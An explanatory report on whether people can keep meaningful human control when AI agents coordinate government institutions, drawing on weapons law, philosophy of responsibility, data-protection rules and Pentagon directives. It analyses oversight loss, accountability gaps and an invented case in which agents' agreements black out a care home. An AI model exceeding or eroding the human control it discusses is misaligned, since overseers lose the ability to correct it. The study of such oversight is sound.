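# Whether people can keep meaningful control of government when AI systems coordinate its institutions

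## What meaningful human control is, and what it would have to cover

Meaningful human control is control over a machine by people who can understand and change what it does and who answer for the result. The word "meaningful" excludes people who are merely present, such as an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 in an argument about weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to driving, medicine and public administration.

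Governance here means making, applying and enforcing public rules and allocating public resources. Ministries, courts and regulators do most of it, but companies do some too. A utility, for example, allocates a public resource when it chooses which district loses power in a shortage. These bodies have always had to coordinate, mostly by letter, meeting and phone call. AI agents could take over much of this coordination. These are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and can act on other systems. The person or institution an agent acts for is its principal. AI coordination across institutions means that agents with different principals exchange information, negotiate and commit those principals to joint action. They can do this at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to consider each decision before it takes effect.

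AI systems do not yet coordinate any government's institutions. Much of the evidence about human control of such a government therefore comes from analogies, the oldest of which is with weapons.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, found that this promise did not fit well with the defence ministry's own doctrine. A 2011 doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. The promise and the note could both stand because nobody had defined human control.

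In *Killer Robots* (2013), the group Article 36 demanded "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 observed that some human always sets the parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not enough.

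Diplomats took up the phrase within a year. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reported in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that many states at the treaty talks on autonomous weapons welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. People were also leaving out what was to be controlled. Some now meant whole weapon systems and others meant certain functions, and UNIDIR urged everyone to name the object of control. Human Rights Watch (2016), for instance, applied the phrase to selecting and attacking targets, which are the functions that an autonomous weapon system, as usually defined, performs without further human action once activated.

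Article 36 (2016) later reduced its case to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. "Meaningful" names the threshold that such a person fails to reach. The group conceded that "appropriate" or "sufficient" could serve equally well, and would be just as vague until somebody specified what they required. It proposed four requirements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability that extends past the commander to the people who build and maintain the system.

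One worry in the 2016 paper applies particularly well to government. The law of war attaches human judgement to a unit, the attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden this unit until commanders were approving a large operation on its broad expected outcome, with many unlawful acts inside it. Coordination between institutions has no agreed unit. A minister who signed off a winter energy plan could nominally be approving every bargain that agents later struck under it. Conversely, each bargain could be acceptable but the total something nobody would have approved. The analogy with weapons is weaker here because it starts from separate, grave acts, while much of administration consists of small ones that add up.

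The phrase spread anyway, and Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, explain its early success by three features: it left room for some autonomy, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining "autonomy". The handbook they introduce applies it to automated driving, decision support, and robots in medicine and care, as well as to war. They put the mismatch in speed between people and AI first among the ways AI challenges control. They also warn against overrating human control, since a self-driving car, unlike a person, cannot drive drunk. Despite the phrase's wide use, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still find no universally accepted definition.

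### In, on and over the loop

Another set of terms describes people's role in a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system act and can step in. With humans over the loop, people set the goals and limits and review the results afterwards.

These terms describe a person's position relative to the system, which doesn't guarantee the quality of their oversight. An official who approves three hundred files in a morning is in the loop but may not have understood any of them, while an engineer who set a system's limits last year is over the loop and may understand it very well. This is roughly why UNIDIR thought "meaningful human control" was more precise than the loop terms.

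It also matters whether a person or the system formally makes the decision. A decision-support system recommends an action and a person decides, whereas a system that acts alone stops the payment or buys the electricity itself. Decision support always keeps a human in the loop formally, but that person may have little real control. Abbink and colleagues describe a drone pilot who has a split second in which to strike and may lean heavily on the system's recommendation. Such a pilot is close to Article 36's button-presser. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, despite signs that it is wrong, automation bias.

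A system that waits for human approval before each action no longer runs at machine speed, so people cannot be in the loop at that speed. They can still be on the loop or over it. Judging whether either position could give them meaningful control requires an account of control that does not start from approval.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives the best-known account of this kind. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "mechanism" to include the machines and organisations through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful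 human control.

The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people it should serve. If those facts or reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies. It sorts new pictures without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if all the cases so far have been alike. A fraud detector that had learned to detect postcodes instead of fraud would have the same defect, and might appear to work well for years.

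The second condition, tracing, is that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person who understood both the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but she is still responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition is not met, because nobody in either group understands both.

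Neither condition requires a person to approve every act. Tracking is about how a system would respond across many circumstances. Tracing can lead to a designer, or to a choice somebody made long before the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that being in control does not require direct control from nearby in space and time. They discuss the collision-avoidance systems of modern aircraft, which coordinate with other planes in an emergency. Pilots defer to the system by default but can override it. Their responsibility may depend on whether they checked the system before relying on it. People can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes.

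The account is still strict. It concludes that the robotic weapons of the time could not meet the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, and that commanders probably could not in practice understand such weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition.

The account has two problems when applied to government. First, it does not guarantee good conduct. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what the commander wants, both conditions are met. Second, and more awkwardly, the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, which might be those of operators, designers, legislators or policy-makers. An army's chain of command gives a rough answer, but a ministry, a utility and a hospital often disagree about exactly this. Each agent could track its own principal's reasons perfectly while the arrangement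 as a whole tracked nobody's, including the public's.

### Four things people might control

UNIDIR's advice to name the object of control is worth following here. In governance there are at least four candidates:

- a single act, such as one payment, one permit or one agreement between two agents;
- a running system, which people might slow, correct or stop while it works;
- the system's rules, meaning the goals, limits and priorities it works under;
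- the decision to use the system at all, which includes being able to withdraw it and do the work some other way.

The loop positions correspond to the first three, roughly in order. None covers the fourth, which is easy to forget once a system is in place.

People can have one of these and lack another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A city that never reviews individual changes to its traffic lights still controls its traffic if it can rewrite the priorities and see the effect on the streets. An official who can veto any one permit but cannot change the rules for granting them has control only at the lower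 level, which is arguably worse.

This is reassuring only if other conditions hold. According to Chin and colleagues, control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and sub-systems whose goals fit the larger goal. People who set rules depend on information from the levels below them. If nobody can tell what thousands of individual acts add up to, rule-makers can only guess how to rewrite the rules. Who has control matters as much as the level at which they exercise it, because a utility can be firmly in control of an arrangement that parliament cannot control.

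### How far AI agents already act between institutions

Deliberate coordination between AI agents was rare as of mid-2026, according to the best account available, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). This study for the Australian government consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. Organisations had plenty of agents but were not connecting them across business functions. Staff members' agents might interact by accident, through a shared calendar or document, and coding tools did create groups of worker agents for parts of a task. Agents facing the outside world mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted forms. Where several worked in sequence, one typically handed the case to the next without bargaining. The evidence is thin (the acknowledgements list ten people for these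 consultations) and concerns industry, so it offers little direct evidence about ministries.

*Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI. The group's members, who come from several governments, see a shift from systems that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act, with capabilities developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) give examples in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*. Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out government services through a chat window, Estonia is deploying a digital assistant on top of its long-connected state databases, and Abu Dhabi's TAMM is building conversational access to workflows that cross agencies. TAMM comes nearest to coordination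 across institutions, but all three put an agent between a citizen and the state rather than having one agency's agent bargain with another's.

Reid and colleagues expect agents to cross organisational boundaries increasingly often, and they sort the possible arrangements by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may work under agreed rules (federated governance), or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. At each step, the deploying organisation loses more of the available controls. Machine speed makes control harder still, because a failure can spread before a person can intervene, and escalation procedures designed for human pace are overloaded. The law may not be ready either. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act, which predates the wide use of agents,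 tacitly assumes that systems have stable risks and that human roles are clearly divided.

Staff shortages also put pressure on human approval of each action. The journalist K. Sophie Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported remarks made at a conference in October 2026 by Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture. Rojas said the government no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop, and wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. In the terms above, this would move people from in the loop to on it or over it. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed, and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. Neither official was announcing policy. Still, Rojas's argument does not depend on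 machine speed or coordination between agencies, so an office can lose its human in the loop well before either arrives.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The main reason, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays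 out of the hands of bad actors.

Most of this concerns the companies that build powerful models. The first guardrail, which describes control over a running system, is the main part that applies to coordinating institutions. Burnham's statement has more content than the 2013 promise, but it leaves a similar gap, because a ministry could honour it even if its officials saw none of the individual acts and had no say over the rules.

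### An invented case: the power shortage

In a hypothetical case, a region runs short of electricity. The grid operator, two utilities, a hospital trust, a ministry and the regulator have each authorised an AI agent to make commitments for them. The agents strike 4,000 agreements an hour, a little more than one a second, and each agreement temporarily moves some supply from one set of users to another. Three duty officers watch the process and can step in.

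In the terms above, the officers are on the loop, and the six bodies work under federated governance. Each agreement is a single act, and the whole exchange during the shortage is the running system. One of its rules might be that operating theatres are the last to lose power. The decision to use the system was the six bodies' initial decision to let agents bind them.

Suppose a care home loses power after forty agreements, each of which was reasonable for the two bodies that made it. The logs are complete, so an investigator can list all forty. But the logs alone can't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires a person who understood how such agreements could combine and who knew they would have to answer for the result.

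## The view that a person must decide each grave act

Nobody in the hypothetical case decided that the care home should lose its power. Some people would object to that even if the agents had brought the region through the shortage with less harm than human negotiators could have. They hold that certain acts are so grave that a person must decide each one on its own facts.

The best-known holders of this view work on weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate is to promote and strengthen the law of war, has urged states to limit autonomous weapons since 2015, and since 2021 has urged them to do so by binding law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012, has more than 270 member organisations working in 70 countries, according to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. In civil life, the view appears mainly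 in European data-protection law, which has given people some right to a human decision since the 1990s.

### What the weapons campaigners ask for

ICRC (2021) proposes that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against people. Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, would remain lawful within limits on their targets, area, running time and number of strikes, provided a supervisor could step in and switch them off. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) proposes similar bans and adds a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. That duty would apply in policing as well as war, and because it concerns the use of force itself, it would also cover new kinds of device.

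The ICRC asks that a person be able to judge every possible strike beforehand. It doesn't ask that a person approve each one, because some weapons, such as a ship's missile defence, fire too fast for that. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines each occasion on which a weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, it says, the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period of its use, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if few outcomes are possible, which is why the ICRC wants limits on these weapons.

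This partly answers Article 36's fear that autonomy would make each judgement cover more, until commanders were approving whole operations. Each judgement is still narrow in scope, but a person makes it earlier. When the target is a human being, the ICRC thinks an earlier judgement is never good enough, and a person must choose whom to strike. Four arguments support this stricter rule, but not all of them apply to civil government.

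### Dignity

Human Rights Watch argues that whether a killing respects human dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made. Whoever decides must understand the value of a life and what its loss means, which a machine can't do, so on this view even a weapon that never made a mistake would violate dignity. Stop Killer Robots likewise says that people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots — they would be processed." Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human being must make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. The ICRC adds that people can show restraint by not using force even when the law would let them.

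An obvious objection is that soldiers already kill people they never see. An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider anybody's individual worth. Defenders can answer that somebody still chose the target and has to live with the choice, but this is a weaker form of recognition than the argument first seems to require.

The campaign extends the argument beyond war. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. Weapons are a severe form of this, so refusing someone a benefit would differ from a drone strike in degree, not in kind. UN human rights officials have raised related concerns about civil uses. Philip Alston, then special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 of a "digital welfare dystopia", and in 2021 the High Commissioner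 for Human Rights called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law.

Only part of the dignity argument applies to refusing a benefit. The points about mortality and the value of life are about killing. The point about reducing people to data does apply, but it would also make most modern administration an affront to dignity. A benefits office with no computers still reduces claimants to a form, and a clerk adding up points on a table needn't see the person either. The narrower claim that people are entitled to be heard still stands. The Council of Europe's revised data-protection convention of 2018 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, purely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

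### Judgement of the particular case

The law of war protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC argues that people surrender, or react to a wound, in too many ways for a target profile, the generalised description that triggers a strike, to cover them all. Their status can also change after the commander has activated the weapon. Objects raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since one of two identical trucks may be carrying ammunition and the other vegetables.

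Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of an AI model of a kind that a weapon could use. In the test, the model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data increased the model's confidence in this error.

This argument depends partly on what software can do, and claims about that become outdated quickly. Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that any machine will ever read human context as well as a person, which is a risky prediction in 2026. The ICRC's argument is stronger because it also depends on timing. However good the software is, commanders make their own judgement before they activate it and cannot take into account facts that change later. The ICRC also says that terms such as "military objective" require judgements about values that nobody can fully turn into a formula.

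Of the four arguments, this one carries over best to civil decisions, though how well depends on the rule the office is applying. An official needs judgement to decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, but not to work out whether she has reached pension age. German administrative law makes roughly this distinction. Since 2017 it has let an authority issue a fully automatic decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment.

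One large difference from war is that a tribunal can usually reverse a wrong refusal and order the arrears paid, so human judgement can come afterwards. A later ruling is less of a remedy for a claimant who has been evicted in the meantime, and it can't help a patient who has died because a ventilator stopped.

### Law addressed to persons

States and armed groups are "abstract entities", as the ICRC puts it, so the law of war can work only through what people decide and do. It explicitly assigns some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine can do technical work for these people, but they must decide whether the attack is lawful. This is fairly uncontroversial, and the expert group in which states discuss autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using them lawfully.

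This argument carries over least. It describes what the law of war currently presupposes, whereas administrative law generally gives a power to an office, and a legislature can say who or what may exercise it. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make a decision of the Secretary of State. A claimant whom that computer turns down can't complain that the law required a person to decide. The Act still makes an officer responsible for the computer, which is a matter for the fourth argument.

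### Responsibility

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would open an accountability gap, in which a killing could be unlawful but nobody could be held responsible. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. But someone who launches a weapon that then acts unforeseeably could not have known what it would do, and cannot punish a machine. Programmers and manufacturers have little control over what happens in the field, and in the United States defence contractors are largely immune from lawsuits over harm their weapons cause. Victims also seldom have the money or information to sue.

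The ICRC's position, that the humans who launch an attack remain accountable for it, is more compatible with the preceding position than it sounds. On the ICRC's account, a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will strike may not launch it, so the launch itself is the wrongful act. This closes the accountability gap in principle, but it is much less certain that a court would convict a commander on that basis.

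The gap is narrower in civil administration because a tribunal can overturn a refusal of benefits, and the department then has to pay, without any official being found at fault. But this works well only when one institution made the decision. If several contributed, the claimant may not know which one to appeal against, and each may be able to say truthfully that another body made the decision. The responsibility argument is therefore fairly weak for a single benefits office and gets stronger as institutions coordinate.

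### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on the risks of autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In both, the Assembly asked for reports and consultations, so the votes are better evidence of concern than of readiness to accept a ban.

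In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly repeated their call for a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously. They asked for the ICRC's two bans.

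The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol on AI weapons, and JURIST reported that a majority of participants thought existing law was not designed for automated targeting. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that the law of war already covers these weapons. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so either country could block the rest. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" at the end.

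The conference closed on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which held the presidency, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Three days later, ICRC (2026) published Spoljaric's statement to the UN Security Council, with a title stating that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

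At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The year before, Human Rights Watch had counted at least 129 countries that supported a treaty. Being "open to" negotiations can mean very little, so neither figure is a forecast of ratifications. The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997 without Russia or the United States. But a treaty on autonomous weapons made that way would leave out some of the states whose weapons most worry its supporters.

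### The civil rules

A European refused a loan by a computer has a more explicit legal claim to a human decision than a person selected as a target by a weapon. France restricted purely automatic decisions about people in 1978, and a European directive followed in 1995. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

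Article 22 has three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own side and contest the result. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an office that has an official confirm each result can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The dispute is then about whether the official had any real part in the decision.

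Britain has moved further from the view. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026:

- Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.
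- Article 22C covers significant automated decisions generally. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

By default, a machine may now make most decisions, and a human reviews a case only if somebody asks. Those who hold this view would call that a retreat, because people who don't know they can ask, or are too ill or busy to ask, get no human review.

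Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a third approach. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for benefits, credit, policing and migration, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. None of this requires a person to decide each case, and an overseer on the loop can satisfy it. The Act comes closest to the view in its rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

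Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 for uses such as those above and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably*, gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies. She complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is supposed to be, and writes that at many companies it is a former senior employee rehired as a contractor to supervise the software that replaced them.

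### One firm's score, another firm's decision

All these rules are easiest to apply when the human and the decision are in the same institution. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case where they were in different ones. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay, and sells the scores to banks and other firms. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

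If that was right, the woman couldn't get an explanation from either firm. Article 22 wouldn't bind SCHUFA, because it had made no decision, and the lender, which had made one, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone complains.

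So having a loan officer at the bank may not be enough to make the decision a human one. If the officer nearly always follows a score produced by another company's machine, the law treats the machine as having made the decision. This makes the requirement that a person decide harder to evade, because two firms can't split a decision so that neither appears to have automated it.

The ruling gives less guidance on where in the process a person should decide. An employee at SCHUFA could check the arithmetic but knows nothing about the loan, while the loan officer can talk to the applicant but can't see how the score was calculated. Neither has the full understanding that the tracing condition requires. SCHUFA's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. The cleanest remedy is for banks to rely less on the score, which would give the loan officer a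 real decision to make.

SCHUFA was also a simple case, with one score passing in one direction between two firms. The care home lost power after forty agreements among six bodies, and the last body to act may not have drawn strongly on any one agreement. Under the Court's test, those agreements might count as forty decisions or as none. Article 22 may not even apply, because it protects individuals from decisions based on processing personal data, and agents trading megawatts need not process such data.

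### Would people do better with a right to a good decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of four possible justifications supports a general right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and being given reasons, that the state should treat each person individually and with reasons, and that machine decisions harm others. He would usually prefer people to have a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning roughly one made by a system that the state has tested and tuned for accuracy while taking account of due process, privacy and equality.

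This objection is serious for decisions about benefits. A claimant mostly wants the correct amount on time, and a right to a human decision may get her a tired official who makes more mistakes than the software did. Human officials can be prejudiced too, and their real reasons may be as hard to discover as any algorithm's.

Human Rights Watch argues that dignity never depended on getting the right result. That argument is strong when the act is killing, but much weaker when it is a housing payment. The ICRC objects to comparing humans with machines at all, because people use the weapons in either case. It argues that the real comparison is between people using tools on targets they chose and people using them on targets they didn't. In a benefits office, this would mean comparing an official who decides with a good score available to one who switched the system on and went back to other work.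 That comparison is fairer, but it favours the human decision only if officials decide better than the scores they see, which the ICRC's argument can't establish.

The best reply for civil cases is that calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. A system can be right 98 times in 100 and still be useless for a claimant whose circumstances never appeared in its data. She needs a person to listen to her. This supports a right to have a human hear an appeal better than it supports having a human decide every case. It therefore leads to something like the British rule, preferably with claimants told about that right.

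### Speed

The other main objection is that people can't decide case by case at machine speed. People who hold this view mostly accept that, but conclude that if a person can't decide a grave act in time, institutions should slow that use of AI down or give it up. The ICRC notes that proponents claim faster targeting as a military advantage, but says it risks loss of control and escalation. Speed and scale also make it harder for operators to understand what they see and deliberate about it, and so harder to hold them to account. The limits the ICRC proposes are partly meant to allow such deliberation. It also points out that states banned blinding lasers before those weapons came into wide use.

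Slowing decisions down can do harm, and not only in war. When electricity supply suddenly falls short of demand, automatic relays on many grids cut off whole districts within seconds, because waiting for a person could bring down the entire network. Requiring a human to approve every disconnection would lead to deaths. The ICRC's treatment of missile defence suggests a solution. People could decide beforehand which lines the machines may cut, choosing ones where a short outage does little harm, and leave to a person any decision to cut off a hospital or care home.

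That rule would be sensible for the invented region, and it would have held the fortieth agreement until a duty officer had looked at it. But by then the other thirty-nine would have committed the spare supply elsewhere. If she refused to cut off the care home, she would have to find somebody else to cut off during a shortage, while the agents were still striking more than one agreement a second.

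## The view that people should set limits in advance and let machines act within them

By the fortieth agreement, the duty officer had a decision to make but hardly any good options left. Some people would conclude that she came in at the wrong point. They think people keep control of fast systems by making most of the decisions beforehand. People choose the goals, test the system and set limits it may not cross, then let it act without asking and review the results afterwards.

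The main argument for this view is that setting limits in advance gives people time to deliberate. An official who draws up a priority list for electricity months before a shortage can consult hospitals, run simulations and change her mind. She could not do this while AI systems were making more than one agreement a second. She can also publish the list, so that people who would lose electricity under it can object while there is still time to change it. Parliaments govern in much the same way when they set tax rates without reviewing individual tax returns.

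This view puts people over the loop, and sometimes on it. It fits the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require a person to approve every act. Even the ICRC accepts something like it for a ship's missile defence, but supporters go further and would let machines make a wider range of grave decisions within limits that people have set.

### What the Pentagon requires

The best-known official version of this view is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the rewrite, told reporters that the directive does not ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

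The directive never defines "appropriate". In 2016, American diplomats said this vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on where a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

Still, the surrounding rules give the phrase some meaning. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. The armed services must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and teach operators its limitations. These rules don't require a person to approve each target, and the directive sets out how to get permission for a fully autonomous weapon.

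Permission requires two reviews by senior officials. In the first, before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering check seven points. These include whether the design allows for human judgement, whether it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether there are adequate plans for testing.

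The second review comes before the weapon enters service, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The reviewers can no longer rely on plans and must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody is monitoring for changes that could make it fail. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again.

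Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews because an operator has already selected the target or a specific group of targets. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire only at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

On paper this comes fairly close to meaningful human control. Operators are supposed to understand the weapon, be able to switch it off and remain responsible for using it. It's much harder to judge how demanding the reviews are in practice, because outsiders rarely see one.

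For this report, a more serious gap is coordination. The directive covers weapons and explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says people still read the directive as applying to the individual drone or missile. But the software that directs many drones at once can assign targets and decide when to strike, and CSIS wants the definition to cover it explicitly. Limits on each drone don't necessarily limit what a hundred of them do together, just as forty agreements that are each acceptable could together black out a care home.

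### How the American rules changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This led to a dispute with the company Anthropic. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), his January memo on AI also "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

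That reading is probably too strong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that in June a Pentagon official was still citing Directive 3000.09 as the department's policy. The directive contains the requirement. But an officer who read a memo about adopting AI faster could reasonably conclude that speed now came first. The official also told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but with the right approvals, the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in the loop.

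On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring they are used lawfully. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A person on or over the loop could satisfy that definition without approving anything.

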